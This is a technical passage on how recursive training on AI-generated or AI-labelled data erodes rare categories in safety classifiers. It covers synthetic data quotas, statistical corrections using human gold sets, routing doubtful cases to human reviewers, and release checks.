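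If the self-harm category survives the first round, the next model treats whatever share the category happened to get as the true share and samples again. The chance that the category has disappeared rises to about 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* that when each model learns only from its predecessor's output, a single category eventually remains, and each category's chance of being the one that remains equals its starting share. A 1% category therefore has a 99% chance of disappearing and a 1% chance of becoming the only category. Averaged over many repetitions, its share stays at 1% in every round, so the process doesn't systematically favour the majority, as a labeller does when it misses more cases than it wrongly adds. The rare category usually disappears because its share starts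 closest to zero.

Overall diversity can stay high long after the self-harm category has disappeared. In Seddik and colleagues' model, the chance that two random messages belong to different categories is multiplied on average by $1-1/n$ each round, where $n$ is the number of messages generated per round. With 100 messages, that chance takes about 69 rounds to halve, and by then the self-harm category has almost certainly gone.

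Bigger batches help a lot, but rarer harms require larger batches. The table shows the chance that a category is missing from one batch, using the shares of self-harm and of hateful content with threats that OpenAI found in its traffic in 2022.

| True share | 100 messages | 1,000 messages | 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.09% (self-harm) | 91% | 41% | 0.01% |
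| 0.03% (hate with threats) | 97% | 74% | 5% |

Chance still matters when a developer generates a million messages, because a broad category contains many narrower ones, such as self-harm messages in a particular language or slang, and each of those has a much smaller sample.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two ways of running the loop. In the first, each round's generated data replace all earlier data. In the second, the generated data join the earlier data, including the original real data.

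For a simple linear model, the difference has an exact form. Let $c$ be the error of the first model, which learned from real data. After $n$ rounds, the expected errors are

$$\text{replace: } c\,n \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c \approx 1.64\,c$$

With replacement, each round adds new random error to the error from earlier rounds. With accumulation, the batch from round $i$ is only $1/i$ of the pool, so its random error moves the model only $1/i$ as far. The formula measures squared error, so round $i$ adds a term proportional to $1/i^2$, and the sum of these terms stays bounded however many rounds are run. After ten rounds, the squared error is 10 times the original with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation.

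Experiments with language models of 9 to 125 million parameters gave the same result. The researchers trained them on simple children's stories and had each model write a new collection for the next. Replacing the old stories with the new ones raised the error on held-out stories from round to round, while accumulating both kept it level or lowered it. The larger size of the accumulated pool explained only part of the difference. When the researchers generated an equally large dataset from scratch each round, without the original stories, performance still got worse, though more slowly.

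Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, calculated how much generated data a developer would need to do without the real data. The batch size has to grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds. If each batch is twice as large as the last, for example, the total error in estimating a simple average never exceeds twice the first model's error. By the tenth generated batch, however, the developer needs about a thousand times the original amount of data, and even more if the training method has its own bias.

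Accumulation limits average error better than it preserves rare cases. Suppose the original data contain 10 self-harm messages among 1,000, and the generator never writes another. After nine generated batches of 1,000, the 10 messages remain, but their share has fallen from 1% to 0.1%. A test that averages over all messages would hardly show the change.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw something like this with a generator of face photographs. Accumulating data preserved large differences, such as those between men and women, but the model no longer seemed to produce glasses and other accessories. Its test error also kept rising, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old, so the guarantee for linear models doesn't hold for every generator.

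Adding new real data in every round gives stronger protection because the new data can bring back a lost category. Seddik and colleagues proved a limit on the expected drift that holds for any number of rounds when real data stay in every training set. To guarantee very small drift, they allow the amount of generated data to grow only with the logarithm of the amount of real data. This condition covers the worst case, so a developer could use more generated data without seeing much drift.

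### When a category keeps its size but not its content

The categories discussed so far are ones a developer can count. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) describes a case in which the count would have been misleading.

The researchers trained an image generator on small pictures of clothing, 80% T-shirts and 20% bags. Each round used 72 new real pictures and 56 from the previous generator. A fixed classifier then sorted the output. The researchers called a bag "typical" if the classifier recognised it at least as confidently as the median real bag, so about half of all real bags were typical.

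After six rounds, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags. But the share of typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level.

The 57% comes from runs in which the researchers added noise to the compressed codes behind the generated images before turning those codes into training pictures. Without the noise, typical bags kept 82% of their share. The noise cut the share of typical bags from 6.5% to 2.8% by blurring their characteristic features. It also made some T-shirts look enough like bags to cross the classifier's boundary. This raised the average share of bags among the returned images from 21.8% to 24.0%, so anyone who counted bags would have thought the category was growing.

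The researchers also recorded how often a run ended with typical bags at less than half their original share.

| New real images per round (of 128) | Noise | Runs that lost over half of typical bags |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 42.2% |
| 72 | No | 8.9% |
| 72 | Yes | 35.4% |
| 112 | Yes | 7.8% |

More real data reduced the risk in both conditions. With noise, though, the generator needed nearly 90% real pictures in each batch to do about as well as it did with 56% real pictures and no noise.

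This small experiment used one pair of classes and artificial noise, and a safety dataset would lose its content differently. A generator might still produce 1,000 "self-harm" messages per batch while the messages became vaguer and more alike, or while ordinary sadness replaced real warning signs. As with labels, counting the examples is not enough, and somebody has to read them.

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to predict such losses without running every loop in full. They trained many models for a single round from different starting mixes, measured how each responded, and chained the resulting probabilities together. For the four settings in the table, their predictions were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 10.8 points for predictions that assumed each generator copies the proportions in its training data. In tests on simpler data, the method worked for nine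 of ten generators and failed for one whose behaviour kept changing from round to round. A developer could use one-round tests to find risky settings, but would still need some longer runs to check that later rounds behave like the first.

### Filters that discard what they don't recognise

Whether it helps to keep only the best generated data depends on what the filter compares the data with. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations, such as hospitals, that cannot pool their records and so judge generated data against an incomplete local sample. Such a filter can reject valid examples because they differ from those in the local sample.

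For data that follow a bell curve, this kind of selection provably removes all variety eventually, even when each new batch is added to the existing data. Each round, the model generates candidates and the filter keeps those closest to a target. The selected batch is narrower than the model's full output, so adding it slightly narrows the pool that the next model learns from. If each batch has half the variance of its generator and the same average, the pool retains about 34% of its original variance after 10 rounds and 11% after 100. The decline never stops, but it slows because each new batch is a smaller part of the pool.

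This is consistent with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result. Their generated data contained random errors, which partly cancel out as the pool grows, whereas a filter with a fixed preference pushes every batch in the same direction.

In one experiment, Qiao and colleagues gave the filter only pictures of aeroplanes as a reference, and the other nine classes quickly lost ground in the training data. In another, ten parties held uneven samples of real images. The generator produced four candidates for each one that the filter kept. After ten rounds, the researchers measured *coverage*, the share of real images that resemble something the generator can produce. (They call this recall, but it isn't a classifier's recall.)

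| Selection method | Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Three standard filters | 0.35–0.47 | 0.46–0.51 |
| Two filters with a shared reference | 0.57–0.58 | 0.62–0.71 |

On everyday objects, all three standard filters did worse than picking images at random. They did much better on faces, and Qiao and colleagues suggest this is because even an uneven sample of faces contains the features all faces share. Their own method, in which the parties jointly compute a reference without exchanging raw data, gave the best results. The image experiments kept the original real pictures out of the training pool, so they don't show how much those pictures would have slowed the loss.

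The aeroplane case is the most worrying one for safety data. If the reference set contains harassment and sexual content but no encouragement of self-harm, a filter that favours text resembling the reference set will tend to discard self-harm examples as low-quality.

### Better perplexity and wider disparities

The measures developers watch can also improve while a minority fares worse. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 short biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. They then gave the model the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of each biography, had it write the rest, and trained it on the result. They repeated this for five rounds.

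To test for bias, the researchers showed the model real biographies and asked it to choose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they compared how often the model was right about men and about women, then combined the differences into one score.

| Round | Disparity score | Perplexity | General knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 16.1 | 42.1% |
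| 1 | 15.8 | 13.6 | 42.0% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 12.1 | 35.5% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 10.6 | 32.1% |

The disparity grew by nearly half, while perplexity, for which lower is normally better, fell by a third. Existing associations became stronger, and the model became relatively worse at recognising male nurses and female professors, who are minorities within their professions and were not protected by balancing the professions.

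The researchers measured perplexity on each round's own training data. Generated text is usually more predictable than human text, so the falling score may only mean that the biographies were becoming easier to predict. The damage did show up on at least one standard test, as a substantial decline in the model's general knowledge. Only the first round clearly fits the claim that disparities widen before general ability suffers.

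In a second run, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. The disparity score rose from 13.2 to 18.8 in two rounds, then fell back to 13.5. By then, accuracy on the profession test had dropped from 80% to 72%, and the knowledge score was no better than guessing. The disparity score can fall because a model has become worse for everyone. When the researchers restarted training from the base model each round, the knowledge score fell less, and the disparity score still ended at 18–19. All the results come from one model with half a billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

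### The case for filtering again and again

Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, argues that repetition can make training data safer. The proposal is to train a model on a large body of text, have it remove documents that violate a written set of principles, train a new model on what remains, and repeat. If each round removes a fraction $p$ of the remaining harmful documents, the fraction left after $n$ rounds is

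$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 50\%$, only one eighth would remain after three rounds, even if the filter didn't improve. The process must also eventually stop, because it only removes documents and the collection is finite.

The assumption that $p$ stays constant is doubtful, even if the filter never gets worse. Suppose a collection contains 900 openly harmful documents and 100 veiled ones, and each round the filter catches 90% of the open ones and 5% of the veiled ones.

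| Round | Open harm left | Veiled harm left | Share of remaining harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 90 | 95 | 82% |
| 2 | 9 | 90 | 46% |
| 3 | 1 | 86 | 13% |

The filter is as good in the third round as in the first, but the easy cases are already gone. If it can't detect veiled harm at all, more rounds won't remove any of it. Young accepts that later rounds may remove less but replies that a second round would still be worthwhile. If the first round catches 80% of the harmful content and the second catches half of what remains, together they remove 90%.

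Filter quality might also fall, because a model trained on little harmful text may be worse at recognising it. Young thinks that a model trained on clean text would detect open harm as unusual, but acknowledges that nobody has established this, and the paper has no experiments. Unusualness is also a flawed signal, because rare harmless text is unusual too.

The same formula applies to documents that the filter removes by mistake. If it wrongly discards 2% of ordinary harmless documents and 10% of posts from self-harm support groups, and makes new mistakes at those rates each round, then after five rounds 90% of the ordinary documents remain but only 59% of the support posts do. Young's guarantee that little useful text will be lost does not account for these mistakes. It is stated for any filtered collection, but it would usually fail for an empty one, because all the useful text would be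 gone.

Young aims to give a general-purpose model cleaner text to learn from, so the loss of harmful documents is intended. But a safety classifier needs those documents as training examples.

### Writing examples to a quota

Developers can avoid much of the sampling problem by deciding in advance how many examples each category should have. Anthropic's researchers took this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Their "constitution" is a list of rules describing forbidden and permitted content. In one example about chemical weapons, acquiring restricted chemicals is a harmful category and explaining high-school chemistry is a harmless one.

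The researchers built the training data in several steps:

1. A language model without harmlessness training wrote requests for the categories on the list.
2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers to those requests.
3. Another model removed cases in which the writer had refused the task.
4. Further models translated and paraphrased the examples to vary their wording while preserving their meaning.

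The constitution supplies the outside information that a purely recursive loop lacks. If one batch contains no examples of a listed harm, the rule still applies to the next batch. The developer can also generate as many examples of a rare harm as the classifier needs, instead of searching real traffic for them.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, takes the idea much further. Its list has 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories, and its dataset contains 1,259,451 records, or about 430 per subcategory on average. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and the alarming vocabulary but changes the intent. A request for support from someone struggling with self-harm can share many words with a message encouraging it.

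Harmful prompts make up 35.0% of the records, harmless prompts near the boundary 47.9%, and ordinary harmless prompts 17.2%. Since harmless prompts near the boundary outnumber harmful ones, a classifier can't do well just by flagging dangerous-sounding words. The mix is very different from real traffic, so developers still need to measure false alarms at the proportion of harmful prompts found in real use.

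Quotas protect only the categories that somebody has listed. If people invent a new kind of abuse, the generator has no instruction to write examples of it, and filling 2,940 subcategories won't reveal that another one is missing. A longer list makes such gaps less likely, but any harm that the people writing it overlook still has no quota.

A quota also doesn't guarantee variety within a category. If the generator writes a particular variant of a harm once in 500 attempts, the chance that 430 examples contain none is about 42%, so the original sampling problem recurs within the category. Translation and paraphrase don't solve it, because they only produce more versions of existing cases. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that freely generated prompts tend to be clean and uniform in style, which makes a classifier's accuracy look better than it would be on real users' messages. Its developers therefore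 modelled the style of their prompts on real collections of text. This should make the wording more realistic, but it can't add kinds of situations that are missing from both the list and the generator.

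## Anchoring labels to human gold sets

A generator can't write examples of a harm that nobody has listed, and an AI labeller can't point out which messages it has mislabelled. For both problems, developers need people to label some of the data. They use those human labels in four ways:

- to train each round's model, alongside the AI's labels
- to correct the AI's estimate of how common each category is
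- to settle individual cases that the AI finds doubtful
- to test whether a new model's recall has fallen in any category, and to block its release if it has

One gold set can't serve all these purposes. A model may memorise the label of a gold message it has trained on, so developers can no longer use that message to test it. Messages that people labelled because the AI was uncertain about them don't represent ordinary traffic, so developers can't use them on their own to estimate how common a harm is. Developers need separate sets, or must divide one set before using it.

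### Giving human labels more weight

A steady share of human labels in the training data caps accumulated error but doesn't remove it. Giving those labels more weight can reduce the error further. In the earlier example of a labeller that misses 30% of self-harm messages, human labels for 10% of each batch kept self-harm at 0.27% of the training data, when the true share was 1%. If the developer weights those labels to count for half of the training, self-harm settles at 0.77%, the same as if people had labelled half of the batch.

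*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) derives the best weight to give real data when each round of training combines newly collected real data with data generated by the previous model. When the two amounts are equal, the best weight is 1 divided by the golden ratio, or about 62%. For estimating a simple average, the squared error then settles at 62% of what the new real data alone would give, compared with 67% under equal weights. The generated data help because they carry information from earlier batches of real data. Unweighted mixing is never the best choice, and it can be far worse when generated data greatly outnumber real data.

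These weights minimise random error but not the error from a labeller's consistent misses. Even with a 62% weight on human labels, the self-harm share in the earlier example would settle at 0.84%. Weighting human labels heavily is also risky when a batch contains only ten human-labelled self-harm messages, because the model may memorise those ten without learning to recognise others.

### Two ways to correct a category's share

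Suppose an AI labels 0.7% of a million messages as self-harm, and people label a random 2,000 of them. The people mark 20 as self-harm (1.0%) and the AI marks 14 of the same 2,000 (0.7%). *Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, adds the difference to the AI's estimate for the full million:

$$0.7\% + (1.0\% - 0.7\%) = 1.0\%$$

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general form. With $N$ AI-labelled messages and $n$ gold ones, where $\hat Y$ is the AI's label and $Y$ the human one (1 for self-harm, 0 otherwise), the estimate is

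$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,(Y_j-\hat Y_j)$$

The 2,000 human labels alone give an estimate of 1.0%, but adding the AI's labels makes it more precise. PPI lowers the standard error from 0.22 percentage points to about 0.12, because it uses the gold set only to measure the AI's errors, which vary less from message to message than the labels themselves. A developer would need about 6,600 human labels to get the same precision without the AI.

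The other method, the Rogan-Gladen formula, dates from 1978 and corrects for the error rates of an imperfect test. If the AI has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $v$, and labels a share $p$ of all messages as self-harm, the true share is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p-v}{r-v}$$

This is the earlier equation for one round of labelling, solved for the true rate. With 70% recall and no false alarms, an observed 0.7% becomes 0.7/0.7 = 1.0%. If the AI also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, the estimate becomes 0.6/0.699, or 0.86%. Such a small false-alarm rate lowers the estimate by about a seventh because there are so many harmless messages to flag.

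Both methods correct the total but not the individual labels, so a classifier trained on the million labels would still learn from about 3,000 wrong ones. However, the corrected share can serve as the target for distribution alignment.

### Which correction is more precise

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that PPI has the lower variance of the two methods in large samples. The table uses their formulas to give standard errors, in percentage points, for a category with a true share of 1%, an AI with 70% recall, 2,000 random gold messages and a very large pool of AI labels.

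| False-alarm rate | Human labels alone | PPI | PPI++ | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

In the bottom row, plain PPI gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the AI's contribution by a factor $\lambda$, estimated from the data. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives plain PPI, and setting $\lambda = 0$ uses only the human labels. The best value for the bottom row is about 0.4.

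Corrected AI labels therefore do not always improve on human labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Even with the Rogan-Gladen correction, no judge estimated win rates more precisely than the same number of human labels would have alone. GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise estimate on an easier benchmark.

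Developers can calculate in advance how many gold labels they need. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides the formulas and warns that treating AI labels as gold leads researchers to plan samples that are too small. Estimating a 1% share to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 38,000 gold labels without the AI and about 11,500 with PPI if the AI has 70% recall and no false alarms.

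### When the corrections fail

Plain PPI needs a gold set with the same mix of categories as the full data. Suppose a developer builds one from 1,000 self-harm messages and 1,000 others, and the AI finds 700 of the self-harm messages. The average human-minus-AI difference is 300 out of 2,000, or 15 points, so PPI turns an observed 0.7% into 15.7%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 1.0%, because it uses only the error rates within each category. Lee and colleagues prefer it because people often label a gold set in advance, and the share of harmful messages then changes.

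This also lets developers choose the mix of harmful and harmless examples. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed budget between the two. For a harm found in 1% of messages, with 70% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the rule gives about seven harmless messages for every harmful one, compared with 99 in a random sample.

But Rogan-Gladen assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. If users adopt new slang for self-harm and the AI misses most of it, 70% is no longer the right recall to divide by. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that reusing error rates can mislead developers. In the study, AI judges marked two models' answers to exam questions. A useful judge has a recall well above its false-alarm rate. On biology questions, Mistral Large's recall exceeded its false-alarm rate by 0.09 on one model's answers and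 by 0.38 on the other's. In one comparison that used the same error rates for both models, the corrected estimate favoured the worse model with high confidence.

The gap between the labeller's true-positive and false-positive rates is the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, so a small gap magnifies any error in the numerator. In an AI feedback loop, each round's assistant writes new answers, so error rates measured on the old answers may no longer hold. If only the labeller changes, the developer can run the new one on the existing gold messages at almost no cost, because the human labels already exist.

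Small gold sets make the correction imprecise even when the error rates are stable. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of review comments were similar. GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The researchers set the corrected share to zero whenever the observed share fell below that rate. This may be harmless for a common category, but 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from under 1% to about 9%, and that range is too wide to correct the estimate for a harm found in 1% of messages.

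The worst case is a judge that reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automatic quality check on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check reported no failures, but people confirmed 23 defects. With an observed share of zero, Rogan-Gladen can't recover the true share, however many conversations the AI labels. PPI would return the rate that people found in the gold set.

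### How large a gold set has to be

Measuring recall takes far more labels than estimating a category's share, because only the true cases count toward recall. A random sample of 1,000 messages contains about ten cases of a harm that occurs in 1% of messages. If the AI finds seven of the ten, its measured recall is 70%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Zhang and colleagues faced the same problem in another batch, where the check caught 2 of 9 recurring defects, or 22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%.

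The number of cases $m$ needed to measure a recall $r$ to within a margin $e$, with 95% confidence, is roughly

$$m = \frac{1.96^2\; r(1-r)}{e^2}$$

For a recall of 70% and a margin of five points, this gives about 320 cases, or 32,000 random messages. Hakimi and colleagues paid crowdworkers 8.3 cents per label. At that rate, labeling each message once would cost about $2,700. Self-harm made up 0.09% of OpenAI's traffic, so a random sample with 320 cases at that share would need about 360,000 messages and cost about $30,000 to label. Several labels per message would multiply these costs, and expert labels would cost more.

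Most messages in such a sample are obviously harmless. *Stratified sampling* divides the messages into groups and samples some groups more heavily, then gives each labelled message a weight equal to the number of messages it represents. Suppose the AI has flagged 700 of 100,000 messages as self-harm. People check 350 of the flagged messages and find that all are self-harm. They also check 2,000 of the other 99,300 and find six cases. The estimated total is

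$$\frac{700}{350}\times 350 \;+\; \frac{99{,}300}{2{,}000}\times 6 \;\approx\; 998$$

The AI found 700 of about 998 cases, so its recall is about 70%. If people had checked only the messages it flagged, they would have measured a precision of 100% and learned nothing about the roughly 298 cases it missed.

The estimate is still rough because it depends on six missed cases, and the true recall could be anywhere from about 52% to 87%. The developer can make it more precise by also grouping the unflagged messages by the AI's score. Suppose 5,000 of them have middling scores and contain 250 of the missed cases, while the other 94,300 contain 50. Checking 1,000 messages from each group reduces the standard error of the estimated number of missed cases by more than a third. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 94,300 messages the AI is confident about, where a sample of 1,000 might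 contain one missed case or none.

Oversampling difficult cases without also drawing a random sample can give a false picture. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, audited a cheap commercial moderation model on 119,442 comments, chosen to include more disputed ones than usual, and 24,965 random comments. The model's probabilities differed from the share of people who found a comment toxic by an average of 25 points over the whole collection, but by 33 points on the random comments.

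### Sending doubtful cases to people

Human labels improve the training data most where the AI would otherwise be wrong, so developers try to predict where that is. This is called *active learning* when the new labels go back into training. joejoe1313 (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describes how Google does this for unsafe advertisements:

1. A language model labels a large pool of adverts.
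2. Clustering finds confusing areas where positive and negative labels overlap.
3. Experts label only these adverts.
4. The developers fine-tune the model on the expert labels, look for new disagreements and repeat.

PulseAugur's *Google AI develops active learning to cut LLM training data by 10,000x* reports that this method reduced the training data in experiments from 100,000 examples to under 500 and improved agreement with experts by up to 65%. That 200-fold reduction is very large, but well short of the 10,000-fold reduction in both titles.

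*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports similar savings for preference labels. On two public datasets, the researchers matched the quality of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human labels. An AI first labels the pairs, and a reward model trains on them. The researchers then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each pair's label. They keep the labels at the top of the ranking, send pairs from near the bottom to people, and repeat with the improved data.

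The method automatically reverses the labels of the pairs at the bottom, where the reward model strongly prefers the losing answer, rather than sending them to people. This is efficient if those labels are mistakes, but a correct label for an unusual preference can look the same. Suppose 5% of pairs come from users who want blunt answers, and the AI labelled those pairs correctly. A reward model that has learned from the other 95% may strongly prefer the gentle answers, and the automatic reversal would then erase the minority's preference. A developer should therefore have people check a sample of the reversed labels.

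Other systems send people fewer cases or make better use of their answers. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) sorts an online retailer's labelling tasks into those a model can answer at once, those where longer reasoning should help, and those that need a person, within a fixed budget for human review. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts review cases where several models disagree and use them to improve the written labelling instructions. One clarification can then correct many labels, including some that no expert has reviewed.

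What the human reviewers see also matters. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites research in which people who saw an AI's label tended to defer to it and felt more confident, without working any faster. The paper's method shows reviewers two conflicting AI answers, so that they have to choose.

### What doubt measures

A model can be confident about a message that divides people. Yadav tested whether the commercial model's confidence identified the quarter of comments on which human raters disagreed most. The model was less confident about a comment from that quarter than about a less contested one only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. When it gave a 97% probability that a comment was toxic, only 49% of people agreed on average.

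Yadav then had the model answer six narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it contained a threat or an insult, and measured how uncertain those answers were. This raised the figure to 75%. On a smaller set of 435 comments, it rose only from 56% to 61%. The model's original confidence still better predicted which automatic decisions would be serious mistakes. A developer therefore has to decide whether reviewers should mainly see contested comments or likely serious errors, because a system that finds one may not find the other.

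Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, look at the models' reasons as well as their votes. They ran five copies of GPT-5.4 Nano, each told to take a different perspective, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Cases where the copies gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts were the strongest candidates for human review. On 1,000 comments, this method ranked a contested comment above a less contested one 72% of the time, compared with 66% for a method that used only the split in votes. The gain is modest, and human disagreement isn't the same as AI error. If all five copies miss a veiled threat that every person recognises, neither method will send it for human review.

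### When every model makes the same mistake

Routing by disagreement fails on messages that all the models mislabel in the same way. Suppose two other models check the labeller that missed 400 of 1,000 self-harm messages, and at least one of them disagrees with it on 150 of the 400. People correct those 150 labels, and recall rises from 60% to 75%. The other 250 remain among perhaps 95,000 messages with unanimous labels, which no reviewer sees. In Lu and Smith's experiment on tweets, having people replace inconsistent labels recovered most of the lost performance, but this kind of check can find a mistake only when the labels for a message differ.

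Shared mistakes are plausible because models often agree with one another more than with people. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had six models label nearly 100,000 posts about the 2024 US election and paid 34 people to label 1,000 of them. The table gives average kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance.

| Category | Between two models | Between two people | Majority of models and majority of people |
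|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Satire | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

A majority of three models found 85% of the posts that most people considered speculation, but only 64% of the hate speech and 49% of the satire. Some of the apparent misses must be errors in the human labels, given how little people agreed. Still, a developer who relied on the agreement between models would think the hate speech labels more reliable than the comparison with people suggests. (The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.)

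The only protection is to have people label some of the messages that the models agree on. In the example, a random 1,000 of the 95,000 unanimous messages would contain two or three of the hidden self-harm cases. That is enough to prove the problem exists but not to repair the training data. If reviewers notice that the missed messages have something in common, such as a slang word, they can search for other messages that share it.

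### Blocking a release

A release check compares a new model with the current one on the gold set and rejects the new model if recall has fallen too far in any category, even if the average is good.

Testing both models on the same messages makes a small gold set more useful. Suppose it holds 100 self-harm cases, and the current model finds 70 and the new one 60. If these results came from two different sets of 100, equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 14% of the time. On a shared set, the developer can compare the models case by case. If the new model misses 12 cases that the current one caught and catches only two that the current one missed, equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time.

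Testing many categories separately also causes false alarms. With 14 categories and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, about half of all harmless updates would fail the check. Requiring stronger evidence of a decline in each category avoids this, but it also misses more real declines unless the gold set grows. A reasonable compromise is to accept weaker evidence in categories where a missed case is especially dangerous.

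The check should also compare each new model with the first one that passed. If it only compares each model with the previous one and allows recall to fall by three points each time, recall can drop from 70% to 40% in ten rounds without a failure. False alarms need a limit as well, or a model could pass by flagging nearly everything.

Developers also have to make sure that the check uses the right information. In Zhang and colleagues' ordering system, the AI judge described a suspected fault in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those descriptions concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart. But the judge could score only intent, personalisation and "brand voice", so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The release check did not use any of these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule, and all 220 conversations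 passed. A safety pipeline could fail in the same way if it had no category for a new harm, or if the release decision did not depend on the category scores.

### When the gold labels are wrong

Human errors distort measurements more for rare harms than for common ones. Suppose about 1% of messages involve self-harm, and annotators catch all of them but also wrongly mark 1% of the other messages. About half of their self-harm labels would then be wrong. An AI that finds 70% of the real cases and makes none of the annotators' mistakes would appear to have only 35% recall. A majority vote of three annotators would remove nearly all of the false cases if their errors were independent.

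Annotators still disagree on some labels even after careful preparation. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected five labels per example for 1,500 examples in each of seven datasets. Ten professional annotators first tried the instructions on about 50 examples per dataset, and the researchers clarified whatever confused them. Agreement, again measured by a form of kappa, still ranged from 0.39 for a yes-or-no question about medical privacy to 0.84 for sorting bills into 31 categories. The whole effort cost $4,078, or about eight cents a label.

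Keeping all five labels preserves the disagreement, but Ke and colleagues count an AI's answer as correct if it matches at least two of them. This standard would be a poor test for drift, because either answer passes when people split three to two. A model could move every such example into the majority category without losing accuracy. A better test would compare the AI's share of each label with the human share and report contested examples separately.

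The choice of annotators also affects the labels. In the election study, people further to the right were somewhat more likely to label a post as hate speech and slightly less likely to label it as speculation. Political ideology was most strongly associated with the speculation label. The effects were small, and the evidence is limited because only three of the 34 annotators were Republicans and the tests treated about 3,000 labels from these few people as separate observations. Even so, a developer who replaces one group of annotators with another between rounds may mistake their different views for drift. Using the same mix of annotators each time, and having some of them relabel old examples, makes the two easier to distinguish.

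Policy changes can produce the same confusion. Suppose the AI finds 70 of 100 self-harm cases, then a new policy adds 50 jokes about suicide to the category, and the AI finds ten of them. Measured recall falls from 70% to 53% although the model hasn't changed. If the developer keeps the old gold labels, a new model that follows the new policy correctly will appear to raise false alarms. People therefore have to relabel the affected gold messages before comparing rounds.

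A gold set also becomes outdated when the policy stays the same, because people find new ways to violate it. In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe constantly emerging threats as a major difficulty in keeping Google's advertising classifiers up to date. Their system puts relevant examples into a language model's prompt, so it can act on a new kind of violation within days. A gold set from the previous year would contain no examples of that violation, so measured recall could stay at 70% while the classifier missed nearly all of the new material.

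Developers can keep a gold set up to date by replacing perhaps a quarter of it with new random messages each round while keeping a fixed core. If recall falls on the new messages but not on the core, the content has probably changed. If it falls on both, the model has probably become worse.

Reusing the core leads to overfitting, even if no model trains on it. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a labelling prompt on 50 self-harm cases and keeps the best. If all 20 have a true recall of 70% and their errors are independent, the winner will score about 82% on average. Its recall will fall back to about 70% on the next batch of messages, and the developer may mistake the drop for drift. The developer can avoid this by keeping part of the gold set hidden and testing only the chosen version on it. Repeated testing would lead to overfitting on the hidden part too, so whoever holds it should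 limit the number of tests and report only whether each category passed.
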